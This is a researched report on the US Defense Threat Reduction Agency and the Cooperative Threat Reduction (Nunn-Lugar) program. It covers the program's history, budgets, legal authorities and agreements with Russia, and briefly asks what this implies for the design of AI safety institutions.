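# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Cooperative Threat Reduction: research joined with fieldwork, and whether AI safety needs the same

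## What the agency and the Nunn-Lugar program are

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the arm of the US Department of Defense (the Department of War since 2025) that works on weapons of mass destruction, mainly nuclear, chemical and biological ones. It funds research into what these weapons do and how to detect or withstand them, sends people to inspect weapons abroad, and helps other governments guard or destroy theirs. Most of that help falls under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program (CTR), usually called Nunn-Lugar after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the US senators who started it in 1991. The program is seven years older than the agency that now runs it, and the two began for different reasons.

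### The fear of 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were left in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. There were about 27,000 of them, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the agency's own history of the program, written by DTRA's senior historian. In the book's foreword, Nunn and Lugar rank Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers at the time, based on the weapons located in each country. It was much less clear who could give orders to the people looking after those weapons.

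General Vladimir Mikhtyuk commanded the 43rd Rocket Army, the largest missile army the Soviets had, with 35,000 men and more than 1,300 warheads at bases across Ukraine and Belarus. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials and officers tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president. Three days after the coup failed, the Ukrainian parliament voted 321 to 2 for independence. Its chairman, Leonid Kravchuk, called the senior Soviet commanders in Ukraine to a meeting in Kiev, where twelve generals spoke and only one backed independence. Mikhtyuk told Kravchuk that his missiles belonged to the Soviet rocket forces and could not become part of a Ukrainian army. Within months his bases were in two new countries and his command centre was in a third. Thousands of officers and men asked for transfers to their home countries, and hundreds of warheads piled up in depots because the system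 for keeping them safe had broken down.

A collapsing state also stops paying wages. Nunn and Lugar recall a vast number of scientists, engineers and soldiers who had spent their careers on these weapons and faced the prospect of no pay, while warheads, missiles and know-how could be diverted or sold. The danger they describe is more theft, or a secret deal by an unpaid insider, than war between states.

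The 1991 act let the United States spend money and lend experts to help safeguard and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union. The two senators admit this was an odd thing to ask of Congress. Americans expected a peace dividend after the Cold War, and the bill would help the country they had just stopped arming against. Russia had to open military sites to its main opponent.

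According to Harahan, arms control shaped the American offer. In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut each side's long-range warheads from about 10,200 to 6,000 over seven years. The new states had inherited the Soviet weapons that the treaty covered, and American help, at first equipment and expertise, was meant to enable them to make the cuts. From the start, the program responded to specific requests from the recipient governments. It started slowly but has since expanded well beyond the former Soviet Union, to chemical weapons in Albania and Libya and to insecure biological laboratories in several regions.

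American inspectors already knew some of these bases. Since 1988, under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, US teams of ten had been visiting Soviet rocket armies, including Mikhtyuk's. They recorded every missile due for destruction, watched the Soviets cut up, blow up or launch the missiles at the elimination sites, and made a few surprise visits. The inspectors worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, one of the bodies the Pentagon later merged into DTRA.

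### Why the Pentagon merged its agencies in 1998

William Cohen was worried about terrorism when he became defence secretary in January 1997. A religious sect had killed twelve people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the attack had left a deep impression on him. He asked his deputy, John Hamre, to review every office in the department that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002), which draws on interviews with Hamre and his colleagues, gives two further motives. The department was losing its expertise in nuclear weapons now that the Cold War was over, and its programs against the spread of weapons sat in separate offices with no common direction.

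The new agency opened on 1 October 1998. Most of its science came from the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which dated back to the military side of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb, and had spent almost fifty years studying the effects of nuclear and other advanced weapons. The On-Site Inspection Agency brought the treaty inspectors, and the CTR program office brought the Nunn-Lugar projects. A small office for chemical and biological defence also joined. DTRA now describes that office as the science and technology component of the chemical and biological defence program, but in October 1998 it had six people, whose job was to draw up the department's yearly program.

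Inspection was by far the largest part of the fieldwork, with 763 of about 2,100 posts. The CTR directorate had 59 people to manage a program for which Congress appropriated $440 million that year.

Much of what one can infer from DTRA's later record depends on whether the Pentagon merged these bodies to join research with fieldwork or to save money. The documents seem at first to suggest that the aim was to save money. The merger appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Reform Initiative*, a plan of November 1997, in a chapter on cutting headquarters staff. Under the plan, staff would fall by 21 percent in the defence agencies over five years and by a third in the secretary's own office. Cohen talked about the same cuts when he announced the plan.

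The passage on the new agency gives other grounds, though. It calls weapons of mass destruction the department's greatest and most complex challenge, and it expects the merger to "break down barriers between their staffs". On the day the agency opened, as Garamone (1998), in *Agency Unifies DoD Threat Reduction Effort*, reported for the Pentagon's news service, Hamre stressed that this was not one of the plan's cost-cutting measures and might even add to the budget. He later told the agency's historians that he regretted the packaging: "we had a management reform parade, and into it we drove a float". Hamre built the agency, so one would expect him to deny that it was a cutback. But the 1997 plan already named the threat as the reason, before anyone had a record to defend. (The money itself doesn't settle the matter. Garamone gives the first-year budget as $1.3 billion and Harahan and Bennett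 give $1.9 billion.)

So the savings were mostly background to the merger. But the case that its purpose was to join research with fieldwork is weaker than it looks. The best evidence is Hamre's opinion of the two main partners. He thought the Special Weapons Agency had "tremendous technical skills" but was stuck in Cold War thinking, while the inspectors had the liveliest culture in the department but lacked technical expertise. Jay Davis, the physicist who became DTRA's first director, also asked in his opening speech for more integration and "internal synergy" than the parts had needed before.

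The agency was organised around a problem that Jacques Gansler, the under secretary who designed it with Hamre, described as having two sides: first stop the weapons from spreading, then defend against the ones that spread anyway. This divides the work by purpose, and each side has its own laboratories and its own people in the field. Research and fieldwork were already connected before 1998. The Special Weapons Agency had developed monitoring technology for arms control treaties and lent skilled contracting officers to the CTR program. DTRA seems best described as a consolidation of work on one subject, whose designers hoped that the mix of people would help. They did not set it up to test whether one agency should do both research and fieldwork.

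Many people at the time thought the combination would do harm. Some nuclear specialists objected to losing their own independent agency, and congressional staff did not want Nunn-Lugar, which they regarded as Congress's main program against proliferation, to be absorbed into a larger organisation. When Hamre's planning team presented the design to the department's management council in January 1998, the meeting turned contentious and ended without agreement, but Hamre went ahead anyway.

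### The partner that left

Accounts differ on whether the merger also included the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviewed applications to export sensitive goods. The Arms Control Association's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency Created* (1998), a report from the month of the merger, includes it. The timeline on the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's website lists only the Special Weapons Agency, the On-Site Inspection Agency, CTR and the chemical and biological program.

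The older account is right. The 1997 plan listed the administration among the bodies to merge, and at the opening ceremony its director, David Tarbell, formally reported to Hamre that it had ceased to exist. It became DTRA's Technology Security Directorate, with 114 people. On 31 August 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary, signed a memorandum that re-established it under the Pentagon's policy office. DTRA's shorter list presumably includes only the bodies that stayed. MeriTalk, a news outlet, reports that the Pentagon is now placing the administration under its acquisition chief. CTR nearly left DTRA too in the summer of 2001, when the department's comptroller set up a task force to consider moving "non-traditional" programs to other departments, but it remained with the agency.

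### Two roles and nine directorates

DTRA is officially both a defense agency and a combat support agency. A defense agency supplies something that more than one military service needs, and in this role DTRA runs department-wide programs such as nuclear weapons assurance, treaty support and the training of partner countries. As a combat support agency, it works to the requirements of the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field.

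The second role can involve work that has little to do with treaties. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, DTRA sent targeting teams to the Pentagon's command centres and to the US European headquarters in Stuttgart. The teams used the agency's software to advise on how to strike particular targets and how the strikes might affect civilians nearby. In 2003 the Pentagon put DTRA in charge of eliminating weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and its people surveyed nearly 70 sensitive sites. The Iraqi government had not requested this work, whereas a Nunn-Lugar project begins with a request.

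The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) describes the agency's nine directorates in the year to 30 September 2025. Research and Development pays for science and new equipment. The Cooperative Threat Reduction Directorate works with partner countries to eliminate, secure, detect and intercept dangerous weapons and materials. On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity verifies arms control treaties and trains foreign partners, and the Nuclear Enterprise Directorate supports the safety and reliability of America's nuclear force. Operations and Integration gives the military commands analysis and operational help, and has absorbed an organisation for countering improvised weapons that joined DTRA in 2016. The other four are Strategic Integration, Information Management and Technology, Human Resources, and a directorate for acquisition, contracts and logistics.

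So the scientists and the people who run dismantlement projects share a director but sit in different directorates, much as they did in 1998. It is hard to tell how far that still holds, because DTRA reorganised itself on 1 October 2025 into what it calls a "J-code structure". J-codes are the numbered divisions of a military joint staff, such as J2 for intelligence and J3 for operations. The details are due in the next edition of the financial report. Some of the old names have survived. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Research & Development (RD) Directorate* (2025), a fact sheet from that December, still uses the old title. But according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA Acting Deputy Director*, an official biography, Brigadier General Jarrod Gillam came to the agency in 2026 as Director of Combat Support, a new title that matches none of the nine directorates.

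### Research, testing, regulation and operations

Four kinds of work run through this history, and everyday language blurs them.

Research means finding out how a hazard behaves, as DTRA did when it wrote the software that the Kosovo planners used to estimate harm to civilians. Testing means trying out a particular object to see what it does, as the agency's specialists do with new weapons at its ranges in New Mexico. Neither gives the agency any power over somebody else's weapon.

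Regulatory authority is the legal power to demand information, set conditions, impose fines or order a halt, while the regulated party does the work. In export licensing, for example, an American company may need a licence to sell a five-axis machine tool abroad. Officials can refuse the licence, but they never handle the machine. DTRA shared in this power for three years through its Technology Security Directorate, which reviewed more than 21,000 licence applications with the State and Commerce Departments in 1998.

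Operational authority is the legal power, money and staff to act directly on a hazard, by entering a site or by securing, removing, destroying or shutting down what is there. The CTR program used it in Ukraine, where American managers and Ukrainian officials ran joint projects that eliminated missile silos. Ukraine gave permission, so operational authority need not involve force. It can also be partial, as when American treaty inspectors at Soviet missile bases had the right to enter, count and watch while the Soviets destroyed the missiles.

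Several governments now have bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Would such a body also need the authority to secure or shut down a dangerous system itself, or would research, testing and regulatory authority over AI companies be enough?

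## Which budget accounts pay for research and which for fieldwork

DTRA's director oversees both the scientists and the field teams but can't fund them from a common pool. Congress funds the agency through separate appropriations. Each has a purpose set by law and a date after which DTRA can't commit the money to anything new, though it can keep paying bills for earlier commitments for another five years. If a detector project runs out of research money, the director can't use the inspection budget to cover the gap unless Congress has allowed the transfer.

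Most of the money comes through three appropriations: research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), operation and maintenance (O&M), and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Account. DTRA also manages chemical and biological research that sits in another program's budget. (Budget years here are US fiscal years, so 2026 began on 1 October 2025.)

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) reported a gross cost of $1.94 billion for its work in 2025. It classified $1.25 billion of this as operations, $676 million as research, and less than $9 million as procurement, the bulk purchase of finished equipment. By cost, DTRA is mainly an operating agency. But the operations figure seems to combine operation and maintenance (O&M) with Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), which has no line of its own in the accounts, and a good part of that spending has nothing to do with other countries' weapons.

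### Research money

DTRA drafts its own RDT&E request, and the Pentagon's comptroller sends it to Congress with the rest of the president's budget. DTRA then has two years to commit the money. It can pay for studies, prototypes and trials, including field trials, but not for running a finished system day to day.

The budget sorts research by how close it is to use:

- Basic research looks for new knowledge, mostly through universities. This is a small line, and Congress sometimes changes it a lot. For 2024 DTRA had asked for $14.8 million, and Congress added $7 million for materials science in extreme environments, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2025).
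- Applied research turns that knowledge into materials, devices and methods. In 2025 it included experiments at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, to improve the X-ray and neutron sources that test whether equipment would survive a nuclear explosion.
- Advanced technology development builds components and tries them out in the field or in large simulations. Almost two thirds of DTRA's research money for 2026 is here.
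- The prototype stage currently holds a single DTRA project, a data system called Catapult for tracking hostile networks.
- System development and demonstration pays for the last engineering work and for proving a complete system.

The last two stages together get about $28 million in 2026, compared with $374 million for advanced technology development. DTRA evidently expects others, usually the military services, to finish and buy much of what it invents.

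The line between research and operations is also less strict in practice than the rules suggest. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's 2025 achievements in advanced technology development include preparing targeting recommendations for the US commands in Europe and the Pacific, which looks a lot like operational work. Presumably it counts as development because the specialists who did it use the targeting software that the program builds, but the report doesn't explain this.

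### Operation and maintenance

Operation and maintenance (O&M) money pays for things the agency does every year. DTRA requests it as part of a larger appropriation for defence agencies, and it lasts only one year. It can't pay to develop a new weapon or sensor, and costly equipment normally has to be bought with procurement money.

Inspection is the clearest case of fieldwork funded by O&M. The account pays for the American teams who check that Russia's plutonium-producing reactors stay shut, and for the people who escort international chemical weapons inspectors at US sites. It also pays for exercises in which troops practise responding to a nuclear weapons accident, for teams that probe military computer networks for weaknesses, and for running 32 US stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests. Some of the money goes to training foreign forces, so O&M and CTR can both pay for work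 in the same partner country.

Excluding supplementary war funding, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's operation and maintenance (O&M) budget rose by about 4 percent from 2018 to 2019. The agency's *Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide* (2019) gives totals of $837.4 million for 2018 and $544.5 million for 2019, which could easily be mistaken for a large cut. The 2018 total includes $314.5 million of war funding, while the 2019 total leaves out $302.3 million of it.

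If CTR cost about as much in 2025 as the $282.8 million it received for 2026, O&M and other support came to roughly $970 million in 2025. This is only a rough estimate, and it could easily be off by tens of millions of dollars because CTR spends money from several years at once.

### The CTR account

The Department of War's *Exhibit O-1* (2026), the budget's list of operating accounts, shows CTR as a separate appropriation from the one that contains DTRA's O&M. DTRA prepares the detailed estimates. The 2026 money remains available for three years, until 30 September 2028, which helps when a project has to wait for a foreign government to sign an agreement or open a site. DTRA can also accept contributions from foreign partners, which it holds in a special fund.

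CTR money can pay for equipment, training, construction and contractors who destroy weapons, as well as audits and small offices in US embassies. It can't serve as a general research fund, and the law limits where it may go (the next section covers those limits). It still pays for some science through the research partnerships that the biological program set up with other countries as part of its work on dangerous diseases.

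Very little of this is demolition. Here is how the account divided in 2014, when it came to $581.5 million, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015):

| CTR program, 2014 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Biological laboratories and disease detection | 320.0 |
| Stopping smuggling at borders and at sea | 152.4 |
| Chemical weapons destruction | 63.0 |
| Nuclear security | 19.4 |
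| Missiles, submarines and their launchers | 5.7 |
| Administration and new partnerships | 20.9 |

Only about 12 percent went to the two programs that destroyed weapons and delivery systems. The chemical line was unusually high that year because it paid for, among other things, fitting out and operating the ship on which Americans neutralised Syrian chemicals. It fell to $15.7 million in 2015, and DTRA planned $0.9 million for 2016. Spending on destruction depends on which opportunities arise, and in years with few of them the program has to maintain enough planning and expertise to be ready for the next one. One such opportunity came in 2025, when CTR disposed of a million pounds of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of missile fuel, that a partner country had seized.

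### Chemical and biological research

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program has its own heading in the research budget, with $1.12 billion for 2026. It reports to the assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs and submits its own budget request. DTRA manages the program's science and technology work, which has $473 million for 2026. In Pentagon usage, "science and technology" means the first three stages of development, from basic research to advanced technology development.

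This is also RDT&E money, with the same two-year life, but DTRA can't use it for a nuclear detector or a CTR project. It doesn't seem to be part of the $1.94 billion, because DTRA's reported research cost for 2025 is close to the total of its own research lines, without another half a billion dollars.

### The current figures

The research figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), and the CTR figures come from its *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026). The chemical and biological row is the sum of that program's first three stages.

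| $ million | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 14.9 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Applied research | 166.4 | 149.4 | 157.3 |
| Advanced technology development | 400.0 | 374.5 | 509.2 |
| Prototypes | 7.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| System development and demonstration | 23.7 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Research management and upgrades | 25.5 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| **DTRA's own research, total** | **637.8** | **582.4** | **709.8** |
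| Chemical and biological science | 491.0 | 473.3 | 544.9 |
| **CTR** | – | **282.8** | **221.3** |

In 2026, DTRA has $2.06 of its own research money for every dollar of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) funding. Under the 2027 request, it would have $3.21. Including the money for chemical and biological science raises the ratios to 3.7 and 5.7.

DTRA budgets two or three dollars for research for each dollar of dismantlement, but most of that research serves American forces. In its 2026 request, the agency said that its research was oriented towards China's weapons, and its aims included protecting US troops and disabling enemy weapons before anyone could use them. CTR is also only one part of the fieldwork. With O&M included, DTRA spent about $1.85 on operations in 2025 for each dollar of research. This comparison is probably more useful to someone designing an AI safety body, because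 it includes the inspectors and standing teams as well as the projects abroad.

### How a detector would change accounts

A hypothetical handheld detector for finding uranium inside a shielded container would begin in applied research, where a laboratory would grow a new crystal and show that it reacts to the right radiation. Advanced technology development would then pay for ten working detectors and a trial at a test range. The project would now be on a different budget line, but the money would still be RDT&E. Managers can shift only limited sums between lines without going back to Congress. If the design needed more engineering before anyone could manufacture it, system development and demonstration could pay for that.

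Research money could even cover a trial at a real border post, as long as the purpose was to learn whether the detector works. Once people start using the detector to look for uranium, the money has to come from a different account. If DTRA's own teams want it for inspections or exercises, O&M pays for their training, travel and repairs, and procurement may have to pay for the detectors. If the users are another country's border police, CTR can buy the detectors and teach the officers to use them. In Moldova in 2025, CTR trained 32 border police officers on radiation detectors it had supplied.

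The budget calendar complicates the handover. The Pentagon published its 2027 request in April 2026, for a year beginning that October. If the detector passed its trials in June 2026, the request went in before anyone could be sure of the result, and the next request would cover a year starting in October 2027. A CTR manager might be able to use money left over from an earlier year. An O&M manager has much less flexibility, because money not committed by 30 September can't be used for new work. At the end of 2025, DTRA had $367 million across its accounts that it could still commit, and another $119 million that had expired.

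Suppose the border police report that the detector fails in the cold. CTR can pay to repair or replace it, but a redesign is research and has to compete with everything else in the RDT&E budget. In a joint agency the scientist may hear about the fault sooner, though the money still has to come from the right account.

### The cuts since 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration reviewed foreign assistance and wanted allies to carry more of the cost, so DTRA reshaped CTR to fit. DTRA's total costs fell by $90 million that year, or 4.4 percent. The agency attributes the drop mainly to lower spending on contract management and administration, but it also mentions fewer grants and a "refocus" of some CTR programs. It gives no separate figure for CTR, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the program. The agency also had $143.5 million less in its Treasury account at the end of the year, which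 it attributes mostly to an 8 percent budget cut across the executive branch.

The program survived, but the administration's 2027 request would cut it by 22 percent from the 2026 level. That would leave CTR 62 percent below its 2014 level, before adjusting for inflation.

The Department of War treats CTR as one of nine kinds of security cooperation with other countries, and the request for all nine together also falls, by 17 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* mentions proposed cuts to nuclear nonproliferation work at the Energy Department as well. But the administration wants to spend 49 percent more on training with foreign forces, which the Pentagon justifies mainly by the benefit to American troops.

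DTRA's own research would grow by 22 percent under the same budget, almost exactly the proportion that CTR would lose. Nearly all of the increase is in advanced technology development. The research increase is about twice the size of the CTR cut, and the two come from different appropriations, so research is not simply taking CTR's money. Although both are in the same agency, their budgets seem to depend on the case that officials can make for each. Officials can present research as strength against China, while CTR has to compete for funding as help for foreign partners.

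The 2027 figures are still the administration's request. The House Armed Services Committee has approved its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, H.R. 8800, but authorisation bills set policy and recommend amounts. DTRA can spend only what Congress provides in an appropriations act.

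## What allows the agency to work on another country's weapons

Congress can fund the Cooperative Threat Reduction program (CTR), but only the government that owns a missile base can grant access to it. A CTR project therefore needs authority under American law and, normally, two agreements with the partner country. An umbrella agreement sets the legal terms for all the work there, and an implementing agreement covers a particular kind of work, such as destroying chemical weapons.

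### What American law permits

The program's authority comes from chapter 48 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The law allows the defence secretary to help foreign countries eliminate, guard and transport nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to work to stop weapons, materials and know-how from spreading. The secretary can provide equipment, goods and services but can't fund a project directly. For instance, DTRA can hire a contractor to cut up a partner country's missiles, but it can't pay that country's government to do it.

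CTR money can't pay for some work that might seem to belong to disarmament. The 2014 text of the U.S. Code chapter *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction* bars spending it on housing, environmental restoration, job retraining, converting arms factories to civilian use or destroying conventional weapons.

At least 15 days before committing CTR money, the secretary has to tell the congressional defence committees what it is for, how much it is and who else is likely to take part. Congress raised the wait to 45 days in 2016 and cut it back to 15 the next year. The committees don't have to approve anything, so they can't block a project by delaying a response. They influence the work mainly through future budgets and laws.

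Work outside the former Soviet Union also needs a formal determination. Under the current U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must find that a project will either help resolve a critical new threat or take advantage of an opportunity to reach a long-standing goal. The secretary must also find that the project will finish within five years and that the Defense Department is best able to do it. The secretary of state must concur, so the State Department can keep DTRA out of a country that wants its help.

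The agency can move faster in an emergency. Up to 15 percent of a year's CTR money, about $42 million in 2026, can go to urgent work despite other legal restrictions. In a country with a working government, the defence secretary has to state in writing that the threat is urgent and that certain laws would hinder the work. The secretaries of state and energy must agree, and Congress gets seven days' notice. If the secretary of state finds that no effective government controls an area, the president can authorise the spending, and Congress only has to be notified when the first money is committed.

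The American side can also stop a project partway through. Any dismantlement, storage or construction project in a former Soviet state that is expected to cost the Pentagon more than $50 million must have an on-site manager who is a federal employee. The manager draws up a list of critical steps with the partner and must suspend American participation if the partner misses one. Only the secretary of defense can overrule the suspension, and he must then tell Congress. For new buildings, DTRA generally can't commit more than 40 percent of the cost until the host country has issued the permits to start construction.

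The chapter has no expiry date, so on the American side the money is more likely to run out than the legal authority. Apart from the rule on permits, the chapter does not expressly require the host country's consent. The work needs that consent in practice anyway, because foreign officers have no reason to obey an American statute.

### The umbrella agreement

Under the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement"), signed in Washington on 17 June 1992, Russia promised to help American officials and contractors enter and leave the country. They would pay no Russian taxes on the work and could import equipment without licences, duties or inspections. American government employees received the same immunities as an embassy's administrative and technical staff. Russia needed written American consent to pass the equipment to anyone outside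 the two governments or use it for another purpose.

The liability terms were the most one-sided. Except in contract disputes, Russia gave up the right to sue the United States, its staff or its contractors for damage to Russian state property or for the injury or death of Russian personnel. It also took responsibility for claims by third parties. If an American contractor's crane dropped a missile stage, and the fuel killed two Russian soldiers and poisoned a farmer's well, Russia could not sue the contractor over the soldiers' deaths and would be responsible for the farmer's claim.

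Russia could block a project by refusing to sign an agreement for it, and the United States was not obliged to do anything Congress had not funded. The whole arrangement ran for seven years unless either government terminated it on 90 days' notice. If it lapsed, Russia's promises on liability, taxes, immunity and the use and protection of American equipment would continue indefinitely, but its promise to let Americans in would end. The United States would still be protected against lawsuits over old work but would have no legal basis for starting anything new.

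### Implementing agreements and audits

The umbrella agreement left the details of each kind of work to further agreements. The Pentagon and a Russian presidential committee signed one of these on 30 July 1992, six weeks after the umbrella agreement, to prepare for the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons. Ledogar (1992) sent it to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in *Letter Dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States*.

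It capped American spending at $25 million. With that money, the Pentagon would develop a plan for destroying the weapons, supply detectors and alarms, and train Russian engineers at American facilities. The Pentagon set the specifications after consulting the committee. The committee had to collect equipment within six hours of learning that it had reached Moscow, and confirm within ten days that it met the specifications.

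Either side could end the chemical weapons agreement on 90 days' notice without affecting work under other agreements. But it lasted only as long as the umbrella agreement, so if that lapsed, the chemical weapons work would lose its legal basis too.

The audit rights were narrower here as well. Under the umbrella agreement, American officials could examine how Russia used their assistance "upon request". They could do this at the sites themselves only "if possible", and under procedures that both sides still had to agree on. The chemical weapons agreement allowed at most three such examinations a year, each with 30 days' notice. American officials could inspect the related records until three years after the agreement ended, and they had a separate right to visit places where their contractors were working.

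These rights covered only what the United States had supplied. An auditor could ask to see an American alarm system and the records of its use, but could not search the rest of the base for weapons that Russia had not offered to destroy.

The program still includes audits. Congress asks for an annual account of where the equipment is, what condition it is in and whether partners use it as intended. In 2025, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency carried out these evaluations in Cameroon and Vietnam.

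### How Russia withdrew

Susan Koch recalls in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations* that when Russia accepted the 1992 terms, the new state had few laws or precedents of its own on matters such as liability, while the United States could draw on its existing defence assistance agreements. Russia could not afford to keep its huge stockpiles or to destroy them, and both presidents wanted something to sign at their first summit. Koch, a former US official, warns that her account of Russian thinking is speculative.

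When the agreement came up for renewal in 1999, American officials expected to extend it through a simple exchange of diplomatic notes. Russia instead asked to change the terms on taxes, liability and immunity, some of which by then conflicted with its domestic laws. It also had a more favorable precedent in a 1998 agreement on plutonium, which gave individuals no protection from liability for intentional acts. The Americans refused, partly because they expected Congress to turn against the program if they accepted weaker protection.

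In mid-May the Pentagon told its contractors that all work in Russia would stop on 17 June unless the two sides signed an extension. Both sides had a lot to lose, since CTR funding for projects in Russia had nearly doubled, from $436 million in the program's first three budget years to $866.5 million in the latest three. In late May the Russian negotiators proposed applying the extension provisionally until their parliament ratified it. This let the work continue on nearly the same terms without first settling the conflict with Russian law. The Americans accepted a few clarifications, including one that limited immunity to government staff, not contractors.

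Russia refused to repeat the 1992 liability terms in other agreements, and it kept new projects out of the umbrella agreement unless the Pentagon's CTR program led and paid for them. But American officials treated the terms as a template. The Arms Control Association reported that they wanted similar protection for the facilities that would help Russia dispose of its surplus plutonium.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Russian officials complained that the agreement would excuse even deliberate damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend Threat Reduction Authority*. An American official called this a Russian "interpretation". Russia still signed on 16 June, just before the deadline, without any change to the terms. The White House's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Agreement with Russia Extended* (2006) announced a seven-year extension.

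On 10 October 2012, Russia announced that it would not extend the agreement a third time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012). The World's *Russia says it won't renew US disarmament agreement* (2012) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman, who said that the American proposal was at odds with Russia's ideas about cooperation. He called for "a more modern legal framework".

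Liability was a real grievance, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the break. Russia had accepted the terms for twenty years and renewed them twice. By 2012 it needed the money less. *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* (Horner and Collina) cites Russian media reports that Moscow no longer needed American funding and did not want to risk revealing sensitive information. Russia won better liability terms in 2013 and still ended American help with its missiles and chemical weapons. If liability had been the only obstacle, that work could have continued.

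The two governments agreed on a replacement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. Its legal basis was a new bilateral protocol and a 2003 multilateral framework that countries had used to help Russia with spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste. If Russia had a claim against the United States or its contractors, the two sides would now have 90 days to settle it before Russia could go to court.

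The White House's *United States and Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presents this as authority to continue cooperating in several areas of nonproliferation, but the list of Russian agencies in charge suggests a much larger retreat. The list included Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, so work on securing nuclear material could continue. It omitted the defence ministry, which had handled missiles, and the industry and trade ministry, which had handled chemical weapons. Thomas Moore, a former aide to Senator Lugar, told Horner and Collina that the joint effort "was going to end sometime, and now it has".

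In December 2014, eighteen months after the new agreement, Congress added its own restriction. Under a provision still in the U.S. Code, CTR money from any budget year after 2015 can't pay for activities in Russia unless a law specifically authorises them. To restart the work, Russia would have to agree and Congress would have to pass a law.

### Beyond the former Soviet Union

By then most of the program's future work lay elsewhere. Its earlier legal basis, the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction*, let the president help "the independent states of the former Soviet Union" to demilitarise. The main fear was at first chaos in a collapsing state, and later that weapons would reach terrorists or hostile governments anywhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, annual funding grew from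 $400 million in the Pentagon's budget to more than $1 billion across three departments, and the work became global.

Congress widened the Pentagon's authority in stages. Before 2014, it had already allowed the Pentagon to fund particular projects outside the former Soviet Union if the secretary of defense made a determination. The 2014 act replaced the regional wording with "foreign countries" and kept earlier determinations valid. Former Soviet states still don't need a determination. This exemption formally includes Russia, but it has no practical effect there because spending in Russia is banned.

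Special conditions apply to work in China. DTRA would have to commit money for it in half-yearly instalments, each preceded by a report to Congress. The report must cover, among other things, whether China has taken steps to arrest Li Fangwei, whom American prosecutors indicted in 2014, and to disrupt his proliferation activities.

In 2025 the biological program worked with 25 partner countries, the anti-smuggling program with 16, the chemical program with nine and the nuclear security program with six. Consent is presumably easier to get for much of this work, because a health ministry that wants a safer laboratory has less to hide than an army with a missile base.

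### Treaty inspections and support for combat commands

Unlike CTR teams, DTRA's treaty inspectors enter foreign sites under arms control treaties, in which each government agrees in advance to admit the other's inspectors. A country that turns away an inspection team may therefore be breaking the treaty, while it is free to decline help from CTR. The inspectors can only observe and record.

The right to inspect under a treaty ends when the treaty does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries had paused its inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. DTRA's account of its work in 2025 lists no New START inspections among its examples.

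DTRA's report for the year to 30 September 2025 lists inspections under the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement, which covers Russia's closed plutonium reactors and the plutonium oxide that Russia has produced. Inspections that year would be striking, because Russia ended American help with its missiles and chemical weapons in 2013. But the evidence is thin, because DTRA gives no dates, places or numbers for the inspections and lists them together with escort duties and "mock missions", which are practice runs. The claim is credible for that year but lacks independent confirmation, and it can't show that inspections continued after New START expired.

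Much of the remaining work is hosting outside inspectors. DTRA escorts teams from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban, at American military sites. These include a plant in Kentucky that was due to finish destroying leftover chemical weapons waste by the end of September 2026. The agency also supports International Atomic Energy Agency inspections in the United States. Its own teams still travel for conventional arms agreements, such as the Vienna Document, under which 57 states open some of their military activities to one another.

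When DTRA supports a combat command, it works without the consent of the country that owns the weapons. Its specialists surveyed Iraqi sites in 2003 after an invasion, and in 2025 its engineers tested weapons and updated the software that planners use against deeply buried targets. The authority to act on this work belongs to the military commanders, and a CTR manager can't use it to enter a site that a partner government has closed to them. The manager can suspend the project, and Washington can withhold money or send diplomats to argue, but the partner government still decides whether to grant access.

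CTR can enter only where the owner of the weapons agrees. The nearest thing to an exception in CTR law is the president's power to pay for urgent work in areas without an effective government. There may be no government to ask in such a place, but whoever holds the weapons can still refuse.

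## How a dismantlement project runs, what the program removed and where it failed

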